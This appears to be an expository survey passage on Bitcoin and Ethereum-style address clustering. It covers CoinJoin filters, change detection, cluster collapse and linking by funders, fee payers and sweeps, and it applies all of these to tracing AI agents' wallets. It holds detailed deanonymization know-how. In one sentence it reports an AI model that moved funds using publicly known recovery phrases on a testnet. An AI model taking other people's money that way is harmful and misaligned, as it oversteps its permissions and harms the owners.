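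CoinJoin filters can become outdated quickly. BlockSci, a widely used research program unmaintained since 2020, has a filter meant to keep CoinJoins out of its clusters. Gavenda and colleagues found that it made a massive number of errors on later CoinJoin designs, both missing CoinJoins and flagging ordinary transactions. They wrote new rules for the three main designs that use a central coordinator. For Wasabi 2.x, one rule required at least 50 inputs. After the official coordinator shut down in 2024 and smaller ones replaced it, they lowered the minimum to 20, which let in more ordinary transactions. To find these, they looked for candidates with no connection to any other CoinJoin or with more than 70% reused addresses, checked them by hand and put the mistakes on an exclusion list.

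The results matched the reference lists perfectly for Whirlpool and almost perfectly for the two versions of Wasabi. One of the reference lists came from querying the coordinators while they were running, which is about as close to ground truth as CoinJoin research gets. No such list exists for designs without a coordinator, such as JoinMarket, where one user picks the partners and assembles the transaction.

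Broader filters, designed to catch every type of CoinJoin, are less reliable. *No Country for Old Privacy* (2026) acknowledges that its general CoinJoin rule probably flags some ordinary transactions, such as a company paying many people at once or a wallet combining its small coins. The rule also misses CoinJoins with fewer than four outputs and those in Bitcoin's newer transaction formats, SegWit and Taproot, because the program doesn't read the part of the transaction where those formats keep their signatures. The number of CoinJoins it detected dropped off around 2024, which might reflect a change of format as much as a change in behaviour. The study had no ground truth, so it could not calculate error rates.

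If a filter wrongly skips an ordinary payment, the analyst loses some links that another payment by the same wallet may well restore, but letting a CoinJoin through causes the algorithm to merge every cluster involved. This is a reason to prefer a broad filter, except when the subject often makes payments with many inputs and outputs. An agent that collects small sums from many customers and pays several suppliers at once could fit this pattern, and a broad filter might discard the transactions that would link its addresses.

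PayJoins are harder to filter out because they can look like ordinary purchases with two inputs and two outputs. Skipping every transaction with that shape would remove many correct links.

An analyst who skips a CoinJoin when clustering addresses can still link some of its outputs through later transactions. Many CoinJoin users go on to spend two or more of the outputs in one ordinary transaction, and the common-input heuristic applies to that transaction as usual. Gavenda and colleagues estimate that such spending shrinks each output's anonymity set, the group of outputs it could be confused with, by 10% to 50% on average, with most of the loss on the first day. They call the estimate conservative from the users' point of view because it assumes an analyst could use every such transaction.

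### How well it does against known owners

For years nobody could test the common-input heuristic on a large scale, because only owners know which addresses are theirs. Nick's thesis *Data-Driven De-Anonymization in Bitcoin* (2015) did so by exploiting a software flaw. Phone wallets that don't store the whole ledger request their transactions from other computers by sending a compact filter that matches their addresses. In one common wallet library, the filter revealed enough information for Nick to reconstruct the addresses of 37,585 wallets. Starting from one address, an observer using only the common-input heuristic could find on average 68.59% of the addresses in the same wallet. (Later papers give the figure as slightly over 69%.) Nick corrected the scores for some errors in the reconstructed wallets.

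This is a recall figure for consumer wallets of a decade ago. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* explains why it was so high. Despite Nakamoto's advice, people often reused addresses, and a reused address can link all the addresses it is spent with. Wallets also combined coins from different addresses when they could have avoided it, for instance by splitting a payment. The addresses of large services formed huge clusters that took part in a considerable share of all transactions, so labelling those few clusters identified at least one side of many payments.

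The paper also reports that transactions merging clusters typically added a single address to a larger cluster, and that two large clusters rarely merged. An analysis made today will therefore probably still hold next year, and a sudden merger of two large clusters is a warning sign. Most of the transactions that caused the largest jumps in cluster size during Mt. Gox's lifetime involved the exchange's own cluster.

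*How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) used better data than Nick. It compared the clusters that the rule produced with lists of addresses that European service providers have to report to the authorities. The rule did well in a first test limited to reported addresses. It never put addresses of two reporting services in one cluster, and it found 71% of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same service.

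Müller and colleagues show that these results are misleading, partly because one large service accounts for most of the success. In a hypothetical example, one service has 1,000 addresses, all correctly in one cluster, and nine others have ten addresses each, all left unlinked. The large service contributes 499,500 true pairs and the other nine only 405 altogether, so recall over all pairs is 99.9% even though the rule failed at nine services out of ten. Müller and colleagues did find near-complete failure for some individual services.

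A test limited to reported addresses also ignores the unreported addresses in each cluster. Suppose a service reports four addresses and the rule puts them in a cluster with six that nobody reported. The test would show no mistakes, even though only 40% of the cluster's addresses are on the service's list. When Müller and colleagues used measures that assess whole clusters, precision was 0.36 and recall was 0.44.

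Counting the unreported addresses would explain the drop in precision but not the drop in recall, because extra addresses in a cluster don't remove any true pairs. The drop in recall probably comes from weighting the services or addresses differently, so that the large service no longer dominates.

The lower precision may be somewhat underestimated, because an address missing from a service's list counts as belonging to someone else, and a provider may have left some out. Saggese and colleagues note that the coverage of the Austrian lists depends on how accurately and completely the companies report. But a few forgotten old addresses would not explain a precision as low as 0.36. The practical difficulty for the prosecutors and judges whom Müller and colleagues address is that a cluster may be excellent evidence about one service and nearly worthless about another.

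Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026), in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, designed a harder test. They checked whether a standard set of heuristics correctly grouped the addresses with known owners in 500 transactions, each of which involved at least two such addresses.

| | Linked | Not linked |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner | 42.6% | 15.8% |
| Different owners | 22.7% | 18.9% |

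The heuristics linked 73% of the pairs with the same owner, but also 55% of the pairs with different owners. Their average accuracy on the two kinds of pair was 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test covers several heuristics together, so it doesn't show how much of the error comes from the common-input heuristic. It also uses only addresses that appear in the same transaction, where false links are most likely. Two addresses chosen at random from the whole ledger would almost never end up in one cluster by mistake.

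Schnoering and colleagues also tested 500 CoinJoins, 100 from each of five designs. Without a filter, the standard heuristics linked every pair of inputs. The researchers then trained a neural network on the pattern of payments around each address. Its best version separated 46% of the pairs, or 63% after they added CoinJoins to the training data. They counted every pair as having two owners, which is a little harsh because each user in a typical CoinJoin contributes several inputs, according to Gavenda and colleagues.

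The similar recall figures of 69%, 71% and 73% measure different things. Nick averaged over small consumer wallets, one large company dominates Müller and colleagues' figure, and Schnoering and colleagues' pairs come from within single transactions. None of the three tests included wallets known to belong to AI agents. Other research, such as Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg's *Ghost Clusters*, checks a commercial firm's clusters against the records of seized criminal services.

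### Which agents the rule could reveal

Nobody seems to have measured how much money AI agents hold on Bitcoin, and the limited evidence suggests they use other networks. Korolev has 89,499 addresses labelled as AI agents, of which 63,372 are on Base, 16,430 on Ethereum and the rest on six other networks with Ethereum's account format. None are on Bitcoin. But many of these addresses belong to ordinary trading software, and the labels come from public sources, so the distribution may partly reflect where people have looked for agents. ERC-8004 registries and x402 payments in USDC also lead analysts to Ethereum-style networks.

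Small agent payments are probably rare on Bitcoin's own ledger because of the fees. The server payment in the earlier example had a fee of 0.00001 bitcoin, or 50 cents at a price of $50,000 per bitcoin. That is about nine times the average x402 payment on Base. Agents that use bitcoin for small purchases are more likely to pay over Lightning, like the agent that Alby advertised. The ledger then records only the opening and closing of channels, and if both sides fund a channel, the heuristic would falsely merge the agent with its partner.

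For agents that do use the ledger, how the rule groups addresses depends on who holds the keys. Copies that each have their own key never sign a transaction together, so the rule leaves them in separate clusters even if they share a developer and a common ancestor. If the copies send part of their income to a wallet they share with the developer, the rule can group that wallet's receiving addresses when somebody spends from them together, but the copies' own addresses stay out of that cluster.

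If an agent keeps its money with a custodian, its payments come from a pooled wallet, and applying the rule to that wallet leads to the custodian's other customers. The agent's balance is recorded only in the custodian's books, so the blockchain doesn't show it.

An agent that steals could produce a false merge like Mt. Gox's. Suppose an agent tried publicly known recovery phrases, as OpenAI's model did on Sepolia, and moved bitcoin from fifty strangers' addresses in one transaction. The rule would put all fifty addresses in one cluster, along with any others the victims had ever spent together with them. An analyst who labelled the cluster as the agent's would count the victims' remaining money as the agent's.

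The rule works best when one program manages many addresses, all generated from one master secret. But if an operator runs several agents from the same wallet, joint spending will link all of them, and perhaps the operator's own savings too.

Even in the best case, the rule may link a much smaller share of an agent's address pairs than the tests suggest. Suppose an agent sells reports for $2 each, gives every customer a new address and pays a $60 server bill once a month. Each payment must combine at least thirty $2 receipts, so the rule links thirty addresses. The next bill uses thirty new ones, so after a year the agent's 360 customer addresses form twelve separate clusters of thirty. The rule has linked 5,220 of the 64,620 possible pairs, a recall of 8%, compared with 69% for the phone wallets whose owners often reused addresses.

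If a customer pays a little too much, the change can connect one month's addresses to the next month's. The wallet sends the change from the first bill to a new address of its own, and a month later it may spend that change together with the new receipts. The common-input heuristic then links the change address to the second month's addresses, but linking it to the first month's requires identifying which output of the first payment was the change.

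## Linking Bitcoin change addresses without fusing unrelated clusters

Bitcoin's ledger doesn't mark which output of a payment is the change. In the server purchase described earlier, the agent's wallet spent 0.0003 bitcoin from address A and 0.0004 from address B, sending 0.0005 to the server company at address C and 0.00019 in change to its own address D. An outsider sees only the addresses and the amounts. If an analyst correctly picks D as the change address, D joins the agent's cluster, along with every address that the wallet later spends together with D. If the analyst picks C, the agent and the server company end up in one cluster.

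In most Bitcoin payments, analysts have to decide which of two outputs is the change. According to *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, 75.8% of all transactions up to June 2021 had exactly two spendable outputs, usually one payment and one change.

### Clues that tell change from payment

The amounts often show which output is change. If the 0.00019 output was the payment, the wallet needed 0.0002 bitcoin, including the 0.00001 fee. The 0.0003 at address A would have covered that, so the wallet had no reason to spend from B as well. If the payment was 0.0005, the wallet needed both inputs. Wallets usually avoid unnecessary inputs, so D, which received the 0.00019, is probably the change address. In general, an output smaller than every input is likely to be change.

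Sellers also tend to set round prices, while change is whatever is left over. C received 50,000 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) and D received 19,000. C's amount is rounder, which again suggests that D is the change. This clue is weaker when the seller sets the price in dollars, because a round dollar price rarely converts to a round number of satoshis.

A third clue is the address format. Bitcoin has several, and a wallet tends to stick to one. If A, B and D have the same format and C has a different one, D is probably the change. The clue doesn't help if the seller uses the same format as the buyer. *How to Peel a Million* (Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues, 2022) mentions a proposed update to the main Bitcoin software that would give the change address the same format as the seller's. If every wallet did this, the clue would no longer work.

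Wallets also tend to create a new address for change, while sellers may reuse theirs. If C has received money before and D has not, D is probably the change address. But if the seller gives each customer a new address, as the report-selling agent in the previous section does, both addresses are new and the analyst can't identify the change this way.

The last group of clues comes from the transactions that later spend the money. Wallet programs differ in the version number they write into a transaction, whether they set a locktime (the earliest point at which the network may accept the transaction), and whether they let the sender replace the transaction with one that pays a higher fee. If the transaction that spends from D has the same traits as the original payment, and the one that spends from C doesn't, the same software probably controls A, B and D. The analyst can't make this comparison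 until somebody spends the money.

### Testing the clues

Möser and Narayanan measured how reliable these clues are by testing them on payments whose change address could be identified from later transactions in the ledger. Suppose a customer pays the agent at address A again, and the wallet later spends that money together with the coins at D. The common-input heuristic then puts D in the same cluster as A and B, which reveals that D was the change address in the earlier purchase.

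Möser and Narayanan found 53.4 million payments whose change address could be identified. They removed those that could be misleading, including payments from the cluster that Mt. Gox's imported keys had fused. They also removed 15.2 million whose change address was already known when the payment was made. Many of these came from the gambling site SatoshiDice, which used only 50 change addresses for 5.8 million payments. This left 35.26 million payments with known change.

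They tested 26 rules on these payments, nine based on the payment itself and 17 on the next transaction. The table gives results for six. The true positive rate is the share of change outputs that a rule identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of payment outputs that it wrongly labels as change.

| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unnecessary inputs | 30.6% | 2.6% |
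| Same address type as the inputs | 23.7% | 3.1% |
| Less round amount (two-zero version) | 46.7% | 1.2% |
| Same locktime habit in the next transaction | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| Same version number in the next transaction | 24.5% | 0.4% |
| Same number of outputs in the next transaction | 28.3% | 12.9% |

No single rule identifies even half of the change outputs. The study left out the clue that a change address is usually new, but that clue would have failed in 14.3 million of the 35.26 million payments (41%), because both output addresses were new.

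The rules' usefulness also changes over time. Round amounts have become less common, so the rules based on the payment have weakened. Software traits have become more informative as Bitcoin has added features that some wallets use and others don't. But a wallet that upgrades between two payments can look like a different wallet, and when wallets began switching to the SegWit format in late 2017, the rules based on software traits produced more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

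One way to combine the rules is to let them vote and accept an output as change only if it leads by enough votes. On held-out test payments, this found about 39% of the change outputs at a false positive rate of 0.06%. Möser and Narayanan also trained a random forest, the type of model that Niedermayer and colleagues used to recognise bots. Its inputs were the rules' votes and other facts such as the date and the fee, so it could learn which rules were reliable for which kinds of payment. At the same false positive rate, it found 82% of the change outputs.

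These figures may be too optimistic for the rest of the ledger, because the test payments' change could be identified only because their owners reused addresses and spent from several at once. About 39% of the test payments had three or more inputs, compared with 8% of the payments whose change was unknown. The rule about unnecessary inputs needs at least two inputs, so it gave an answer for a third of the test payments but only 13% of the others.

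### How a few wrong links fuse millions of addresses

Möser and Narayanan then applied their models to the 310 million payments whose change was unknown. At least one rule gave an answer for all but 10.5 million of them. They accepted an output as change only if the model gave it a probability of at least 99%, a threshold that had produced a false positive rate of 0.044% in the test. They used a higher threshold for payments with unspent outputs, to keep the error rate the same. This produced 155.56 million change addresses.

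In one study, merging each change address with the cluster that had made the payment caused one cluster to grow to 223.9 million addresses. That cluster contained 113 of the 273 services, such as exchanges and gambling sites, for which the study had labels. This is cluster collapse, in which a few wrong links fuse many unrelated clusters into one very large cluster.

A rate of 0.044% sounds tiny, but each of the 299.5 million payments has an output that the model could mistake for change. If the measured rate carries over, there should be

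299,500,000 × 0.00044 ≈ 132,000 wrong links.

At an error rate of 0.044%, fewer than one in a thousand accepted links is wrong. Most wrong links do little harm because they attach a small cluster to one it doesn't belong to. The damage comes from the few that connect two large services, which are almost unavoidable because large services pay each other so often. If one exchange makes 10,000 payments to another, the expected number of wrong links between them is 4.4. If the errors are independent, the chance of none is 0.99956 to the power of 10,000, or about 1.2%. A single wrong link fuses the two exchanges, and a third exchange fused with either one joins them both.

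The true error rate for such payments may also be higher than 0.044%. In a separate check of 268,774 payments between labelled services, Möser and Narayanan found that the model scored a randomly chosen payment output above a randomly chosen change output about 2.4% of the time, compared with 0.14% in the main test. The model therefore seems to do worse on payments between services, which are the ones most likely to cause a collapse.

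Errors like these are also hard to find afterwards. *Bitcoin Address Clustering Method Based on Multiple Heuristic Conditions* (He, He et al., 2021) points out that a clustering program cannot detect when it has mislabelled a payment as change. The program keeps merging, and by the time anyone inspects the result, the wrong link is hidden among many later ones.

### Forbidding certain merges

The random forest can also identify payments with confidence, and Möser and Narayanan used this to prevent the collapse. If the model gives an output a probability of 1% or less of being change, the sender and the recipient are almost certainly different parties, so the program bans their clusters from merging. It then skips any merge that would break either cluster's bans. In the example of the two exchanges, the model would wrongly label about four payments as change, but it would probably identify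 thousands of others as payments to someone else. Any one of those would create a ban that blocks all the wrong merges.

This constrained union-find algorithm blocked 413,608 merges. Adding the change addresses increased the Mt. Gox cluster by about 10%, to 14.5 million addresses, compared with 223.9 million without the constraints. Known errors among the labelled services fell to seven cases in which two services shared a cluster.

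The result still depends on a strict threshold. When Möser and Narayanan relaxed it to allow a false positive rate of 0.1%, the number of such cases rose to 12, and at 1% it rose to 60. A 1% false positive rate is lower than that of most rules in the table that use only the payment itself, but it is still too high for merging clusters safely, even with the bans in place.

A wrong ban blocks a correct merge, and two clusters that never paid each other have no ban between them, so a third cluster can still connect them. Unlike with the common-input heuristic, the result also depends on the order of the transactions. If there is a ban between clusters X and Y, and two change addresses suggest merging cluster Z with X and with Y, the first merge succeeds and the second fails. Labelled services can be used to detect only errors that involve them. The largest cluster after constrained merging had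 40.5 million addresses, mostly from millions of tiny clusters, and it is unknown whether they all have one owner.

An older method, described in *Automatic Bitcoin Address Clustering* by Ermilov, Panov and Yanovich, used names that websites and forums had attached to addresses to forbid some merges, such as those that would put two different exchanges in one cluster. Without any bans, the largest cluster had 26.7 million addresses and included exchanges, gambling sites and darknet markets. Public labels cover only a limited number of services, which is why Möser and Narayanan used the payments themselves to decide which merges to forbid. The two methods could be combined, and public labels may be useful for agents. If two unrelated operators publish their agents' addresses, an analyst can forbid any merge that would put both operators' addresses in one cluster.

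Another approach merges addresses first and splits the clusters later. The neural network that Schnoering and colleagues tested on CoinJoins can guide the splitting by measuring how similar two addresses' surroundings are. Within each cluster, the method joins the most similar addresses first and the least similar last, then undoes the joins between groups that are too different. On the labelled pairs of addresses from the previous section, wrong links fell from 22.7% of all pairs to 8.8%. Correct links also fell, from 42.6% to 32.9%, so precision rose but recall dropped.

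The same researchers tested their own implementation of Möser and Narayanan's method on these pairs. Its average accuracy was 57.6%, slightly below the standard heuristics' 59.2%, and it hardly reduced the number of wrong links. This is a poor result for a model that had found 82% of change outputs with so few errors, although the re-implementation may not match the original. The test used only addresses belonging to businesses, whose transactions can differ from the simple pattern of one payment and one change output.

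### Following a chain of payments

Change links transactions as well as addresses. Suppose a wallet has one output of 0.01 bitcoin and makes a series of small payments. The first payment leaves about 0.0095 in change, which the wallet spends on the second payment, leaving about 0.009, and so on. Analysts call this a peel chain, because each payment peels a little off the original sum. Anyone who can identify the change at every step can follow the wallet until the original sum is spent.

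Kappos and colleagues designed a rule for doing this. It starts from a cluster that the common-input heuristic has already built and records the cluster's habits, such as its address types, the software traits of its transactions, and whether it tends to put the change first or last in the list of outputs. For each payment, the rule then looks for outputs that fit these habits:

1. The output is in the position where the cluster usually puts its change.
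2. Its address has a type that the cluster uses.
3. Somebody has spent it, in a transaction with traits that the cluster's own transactions have.

If exactly one output passes, the rule treats it as the change and moves on to the next transaction. If none or several pass, it stops.

To test the rule, the team used 60 clusters that the analysis company Chainalysis had confirmed to belong to a single service each. They followed the chains from each cluster and checked whether Chainalysis had labelled the newly found transactions as someone else's. They did the same with four older rules based on first use. One of these, published by Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues in 2013, treats an output as change if its address is the only new one in the transaction.

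| Rule | New transactions per 100 already in the cluster | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster's habits, final version | 124 | 0.02% |
| Cluster's habits, first version | 147 | 0.62% |
| First use, plus limits on amount and number of inputs | 29 | 12.7% |
| First use, without CoinJoins | 74 | 48.7% |
| First use (Meiklejohn and colleagues) | 80 | 51.6% |
| First use, payments with two outputs only | 93 | 64.2% |

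The next-best rule, which Ermilov and colleagues used, has a false discovery rate of 12.7%. Among other conditions, it accepts an output only if the amount has more than four decimal places.

The new rule's 0.02% error rate is probably too low. The first version had a rate of 0.62%. Kappos and colleagues examined its mistakes, added a condition to avoid them, and measured the rate again on the same 60 clusters. They also counted every unlabeled transaction as correct, so their test would usually miss a chain that strayed into a private person's wallet. None of the clusters belonged to individuals, whose habits may be less regular than those of a service that scripts its payments. The same lenient counting also lowered the older rules' error rates, though, so the large gap between them and the new rule is still informative.

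The rates in this table are false discovery rates, so they are not comparable with the false positive rates above. A rule's false positive rate is its number of wrong links divided by the number of payment outputs it could have wrongly linked. Its false discovery rate is its number of wrong links divided by all the links it made, which equals 100% minus its precision. Suppose a rule applied to 1,000 payments identifies a change output in 100 of them and is wrong in 10. Its false positive rate is 1% (10 of 1,000), but its false discovery rate is 10% (10 of 100).

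For Möser and Narayanan's 155.56 million accepted links, the estimated 132,000 errors give a false discovery rate of about 0.08%. This is higher than Kappos and colleagues' 0.02%, but the two studies counted different things, so the difference doesn't show that Kappos and colleagues' rule is better. When a rule follows a chain of transactions, one wrong link leads it to another party's money, and it keeps adding wrong transactions from there. This helps explain how the older rules reached rates of 50% or more.

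The 2013 rule also performs badly on the whole ledger. When Möser and Narayanan applied it to the payments with unknown change, it put 298.4 million addresses and 177 of the labelled services into one cluster. Meiklejohn and colleagues had warned that their 2013 rule needed manual corrections to prevent such merging.

### Change in the wallets of AI agents

Identifying change would greatly increase recall for some agents. The report-selling agent in the previous section had 360 customer addresses, which the common-input heuristic left in twelve monthly clusters with a recall of 8%. Suppose each monthly bill leaves change that the wallet spends on the next bill. Two customer addresses that are *d* months apart end up in one cluster only if the analyst identifies the change in each of the *d* payments between them. If the analyst has an 82% chance of identifying the change in each payment,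 the expected recall rises to 52%. Möser and Narayanan's model identified a change output with enough confidence in only about half of the payments on the wider ledger, and with a probability of 50% the expected recall is 22%.

Most of the wrong links would join agents to the companies they pay. If 5,000 agents each paid the same server company once a month, they would make 60,000 payments a year, and a false positive rate of 0.044% would produce about 26 wrong links. Each wrong link would put an agent into the company's cluster, so the company's money would count as the agent's, and the 26 agents would look like one. Bans would prevent most of this, because each agent also makes eleven other payments to the company that year, but they work only if the analyst already knows that the company's receiving addresses belong together.

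Agents are likely to use similar wallet software, since many operators install the same packages. This helps an analyst who follows a single agent, because if the software always puts the change last, for example, the analyst can identify it in every payment. In the study by Kappos and colleagues, the change was always in the same position in 18 of the 60 confirmed clusters, and most clusters had only one combination of software traits.

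The same uniformity makes it harder to tell agents apart. The rule works because different parties usually have different habits, and Kappos and colleagues warn that it would stop working if everyone had the same habits. Among their 120 clusters (the 60 confirmed ones and 60 that contained CoinJoins), 26 already shared the same traits, which matched the default settings of the standard Bitcoin wallet. Investigators tried to follow a 2011 withdrawal from Mt. Gox to Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixes users' coins, but the rule stopped after one step because both outputs looked the same. Wallets in 2011 had none of the features that now distinguish them.

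Stopping early causes a false split, but payments between two agents with the same software could also cause false merges. Suppose agent 1 pays agent 2, and the software puts the change first or last at random. Agent 2 spends the money within the hour, while agent 1 leaves its change untouched for a week. During that week, only agent 2's output has been spent, as the rule requires, and its traits match agent 1's. The rule would treat agent 2's address as agent 1's change address and continue into agent 2's wallet.

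Unspent change is a particular problem for anyone who wants to know what an agent holds now. In a peel chain, the earlier addresses are empty and the remaining money is at the last change address. An analyst could correctly link a hundred of an agent's old addresses, miss the last one and conclude that the agent has nothing. The last output has no next transaction, so the clues from software traits don't apply and the rule by Kappos and colleagues doesn't cover it. For such payments, Möser and Narayanan trained a second model that uses only the clues in the payment itself.

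None of these methods work on Ethereum, Base or Solana, where most of the known agent wallets are, because payments there produce no change. If an agent makes a thousand x402 payments from one address on Base, the payments create no change addresses and don't reveal any other addresses it controls.

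## Linking accounts on Ethereum, Base and Solana

Ethereum, Base and Solana record account balances, so an ordinary payment comes out of one account and leaves no change. Bitcoin's two main clustering rules therefore don't apply to these payments.

Analysts link accounts using facts such as who first funded an account, who pays its fees, who has permission to spend from it, and where its money ends up. The ledger usually records these facts publicly, but inferring a common controller from them is guesswork. It often fails because a company with thousands of customers can leave the same records as one person with thousands of accounts.

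### Who signs, who submits and who pays the fee

Suppose an agent pays five cents in USDC through x402 for a weather report, from address P on Base. It uses P's key to sign an authorisation containing the payer's address, the seller's address R, the amount, the validity period and a single-use number. The facilitator submits the authorisation in a transaction from its own address, F, and pays the fee from F's ether. The USDC contract checks the agent's signature and moves 0.05 USDC from P's balance to R's.

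The ledger lists F as the sender of this transaction. P appears only in two log entries from the USDC program, one showing that P authorised a payment with that number and the other that 0.05 USDC went from P to R. On Ethereum the sender of a transaction normally spends the money, so a program written for ordinary transactions would identify F as the buyer of the weather report.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136,708,672 x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The payments had 491,587 payers and 116,781 recipients, but facilitators submitted all of them from only 129 addresses, so grouping payers by submitting address would wrongly link many of them.

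An analyst who took the submitter for the payer would therefore put about 3,800 payers into each cluster on average. These clusters would also merge. Coinbase's facilitator, which handled 63.5% of the payments, sends from 40 addresses. Ling and colleagues found nine submitting addresses whose shares of all payments differed by no more than about 0.02 percentage points, and inferred that one operator's software was spreading its work evenly among them. A payer whose payments went through two such addresses would connect them, and the union-find algorithm would merge everyone who had used either. The result would probably be one cluster containing most of the 491,587 payers, with up to 121 billion pairs of payers. Nearly all of these pairs would be false, since Ling and colleagues could link only about 7% of the payers to any cluster.

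Analysts can correct this error by taking the payer from the log entry for the authorisation. Ling and colleagues did this for every payment and checked that the same address appeared as the source of the transfer. They also ignored the submitting addresses when they looked for groups in the payment network, because a facilitator's address appears in every payment it forwards and would link unrelated operators.

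Totals for x402 also have to exclude the submitters' other transactions. On Base, 5,587 addresses submitted at least one authorised USDC transfer, for x402 or another purpose. Their transactions moved $42.3 billion in USDC, about 960 times the x402 total of $44.1 million. Counting only authorised transfers gives $772 million. Ling and colleagues reached $44.1 million by also requiring that the submitter belong to one of 30 publicly listed facilitators, which leaves out any x402 payments made through unlisted ones.

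Smart accounts create a similar problem. Xia and colleagues describe ERC-4337, the main standard for them, in which each user signs a request and a service called a bundler collects requests and submits them together to a program that all such accounts share. The bundler is the transaction's sender, so an analyst has to read the individual requests to see whose accounts acted.

Applying Bitcoin's common-input rule to Solana transactions with several signatures would wrongly group x402 buyers with their facilitators, because the facilitator signs for the fee and the buyer signs for the money. As in a CoinJoin, each party signs only for its own part. Ling and colleagues found 227,133 payers on Solana whose fees came from 23 facilitator addresses, so treating co-signers as one owner would fail there as badly as on Base. Solana also has no log entry for authorised payments, so Ling and colleagues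 counted every USDC transfer whose fee a listed facilitator had paid. They describe the total, 49.5 million, as an upper limit.

A shared fee payer is better evidence when it isn't a service. If one private address pays the fees for the same ten wallets for months, and for no others, the ten probably have one operator. The fee can also be a clue. On Ethereum, a sender can offer a tip for faster processing, and wallet software usually sets it automatically. *Anonymity Analysis of the Umbra Stealth Address Scheme on Ethereum* (2023) proposes linking addresses that use the same unusual tip, on the theory that somebody changed the setting by hand and left it. In an x402 payment, the tip depends on the facilitator's settings, so it isn't evidence about the buyer.

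### Who sent the first money

A new ordinary account has no ether, so it can't pay a fee until somebody sends it some. Nearly every account that has submitted a transaction on Ethereum or Base therefore has a first funder. The funding link is the inference that an account and its first funder are related, and it can be applied to far more accounts than joint spending could be. An operator who sets up ten agent wallets will often fund all ten from one account.

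x402 weakens the link for agents in particular. A wallet that only signs authorisations never pays a fee, so it may never receive any ether. Ling and colleagues therefore followed USDC, which a payer must receive from somewhere before it can spend it.

Exchanges are the main source of false merges. Suppose an exchange's payout wallet was the first funder of 10,000 accounts, and 20 of these are agent wallets that one operator set up. Grouping by first funder gives a cluster with 49,995,000 pairs of accounts, of which 190 link the operator's agents. An analyst can ignore any funder with very many recipients, but this leaves each of the 20 agent wallets in its own cluster.

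*Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026) excludes very active addresses from its study of funding networks on Solana, which makes its groups of linked wallets less dependent on a few busy accounts. The paper calls each group a "team", but only in the sense of a possible coordination group, because a common service or distributor can connect people who don't know each other. Excluding busy addresses doesn't provide an error rate, which would require off-chain evidence of who owns the wallets.

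The same study freezes its network at a fixed time because a network built later can include links that nobody could have seen earlier. The date also matters when clustering agent wallets. If investigators learn in September that a wallet's first funder belongs to a known operator, the September cluster does not show what they could have known in June.

### Deposit addresses and permissions to spend

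In 2020, Friedhelm Victor proposed the first clustering rules designed for Ethereum, after an earlier study had found that Bitcoin's methods were hard to carry over because the two networks differ technically. According to *Behavior-aware Account De-anonymization on Ethereum Interaction Graph* (2022), Victor's rules use patterns in exchange deposit addresses, airdrops (free distributions of tokens) and permissions to spend tokens. The deposit-address rule worked best. Over Ethereum's first four years, the rules grouped 17.9% of active ordinary accounts, which suggested that more than 340,000 parties each controlled several addresses.

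The 17.9% is well below the share on Bitcoin, where joint spending linked about two-thirds of all addresses to at least one other. Ethereum users tend to keep one account, so many of the other 82.1% may have had no second address to find. The 17.9% measures only coverage. A rule can link many accounts wrongly, and its precision can't be measured without a list of known owners.

The deposit rule relies on exchanges giving each customer a separate deposit address and forwarding what arrives to a main wallet. If two accounts pay into the same deposit address, they probably belong to the same customer. Exchanges don't publish these addresses, so the analyst has to identify them. *Tutela* (2022), which presents an open-source privacy tool, identifies them using a list of exchanges' main wallets and limits on the difference between the amounts received and forwarded and on the time between the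 two transfers. Suppose account X sends 1.5 ether to address D, and D forwards 1.4995 ether to an exchange's main wallet ten minutes later. The tool then treats D as a deposit address, and if account Y pays into D a month later, it links X and Y.

According to *Tutela*, all the uncertainty in this rule comes from identifying deposit addresses. That seems too optimistic, because people can pay into somebody else's deposit address. If a seller gives customers the deposit address of an exchange account, the rule would put all the customers in one cluster. This is mostly a risk with larger purchases, because an exchange would probably let five-cent payments accumulate before forwarding them, so the amounts wouldn't match.

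Victor's airdrop rule exploits the habit of claiming free tokens with many addresses. Participants often bring the tokens together afterwards, which connects the addresses.

The holder of a token such as USDC can approve another address to spend up to a set amount from the holder's balance. Most approvals go to trading programs and give no information about ownership, but when one ordinary account approves another, the same person may own both. With AI agents, whether to group the two accounts depends on what the cluster is meant to measure. An operator with $20,000 in USDC could approve an agent's address to spend $50 of it, which is a normal way to give an agent a budget. The accounts belong together in a cluster of everything the operator controls, but the agent can spend only the $50 plus whatever its own address holds.

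### Owner keys and sweeps

A smart account's program stores the addresses whose signatures it accepts. If the same address can sign for twelve smart accounts, whoever holds its key can move the money in all twelve. This is the strongest link on these networks because the program enforces the control, so the analyst doesn't have to infer it from payments.

However, a wallet company may put its own key in every customer's account to help those who lose access, and an analyst who linked accounts by that key would treat all the customers as one. The analyst therefore needs to check whether a key can spend alone or only together with another. Someone also has to pay for the computation that creates an account, and that payment can provide a further link, although the payer may again be a platform. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement in which creating a basic smart account used about 18 times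 as much computation as an ordinary transfer. Nobody seems to have published how many agent wallets share an owner key, or how often the shared key belongs to a company.

A sweep moves the money in several accounts to one address. The Umbra scheme gives a recipient a new address for every payment, so that outsiders can't see that the payments go to the same person. If the recipient then sweeps several of these addresses into one account, an analyst can link those addresses. *Anonymity Analysis of the Umbra Stealth Address Scheme on Ethereum* calls this the collector pattern.

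Sweeps can link far more addresses than joint spending does. The report-selling agent in the Bitcoin example used a new address for each of its 360 customers, and the common-input rule found 8% of the true pairs. If the agent did the same on Base, it would have to move each customer's $2 to a common address before paying its $60 server bill. If it always swept to the same address, the sweeps would link all 360 customer addresses.

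But 360 strangers buying from one shop also send money from many addresses to one. A sweep usually empties the account and a purchase usually doesn't, so an analyst can require that nearly the whole balance moves. This doesn't exclude exchanges, which routinely empty their customers' deposit addresses into a main wallet. As with joint spending, the link is correct because the exchange controls all the addresses, but the money belongs to the customers.

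### Funding trees among reviewers of agents

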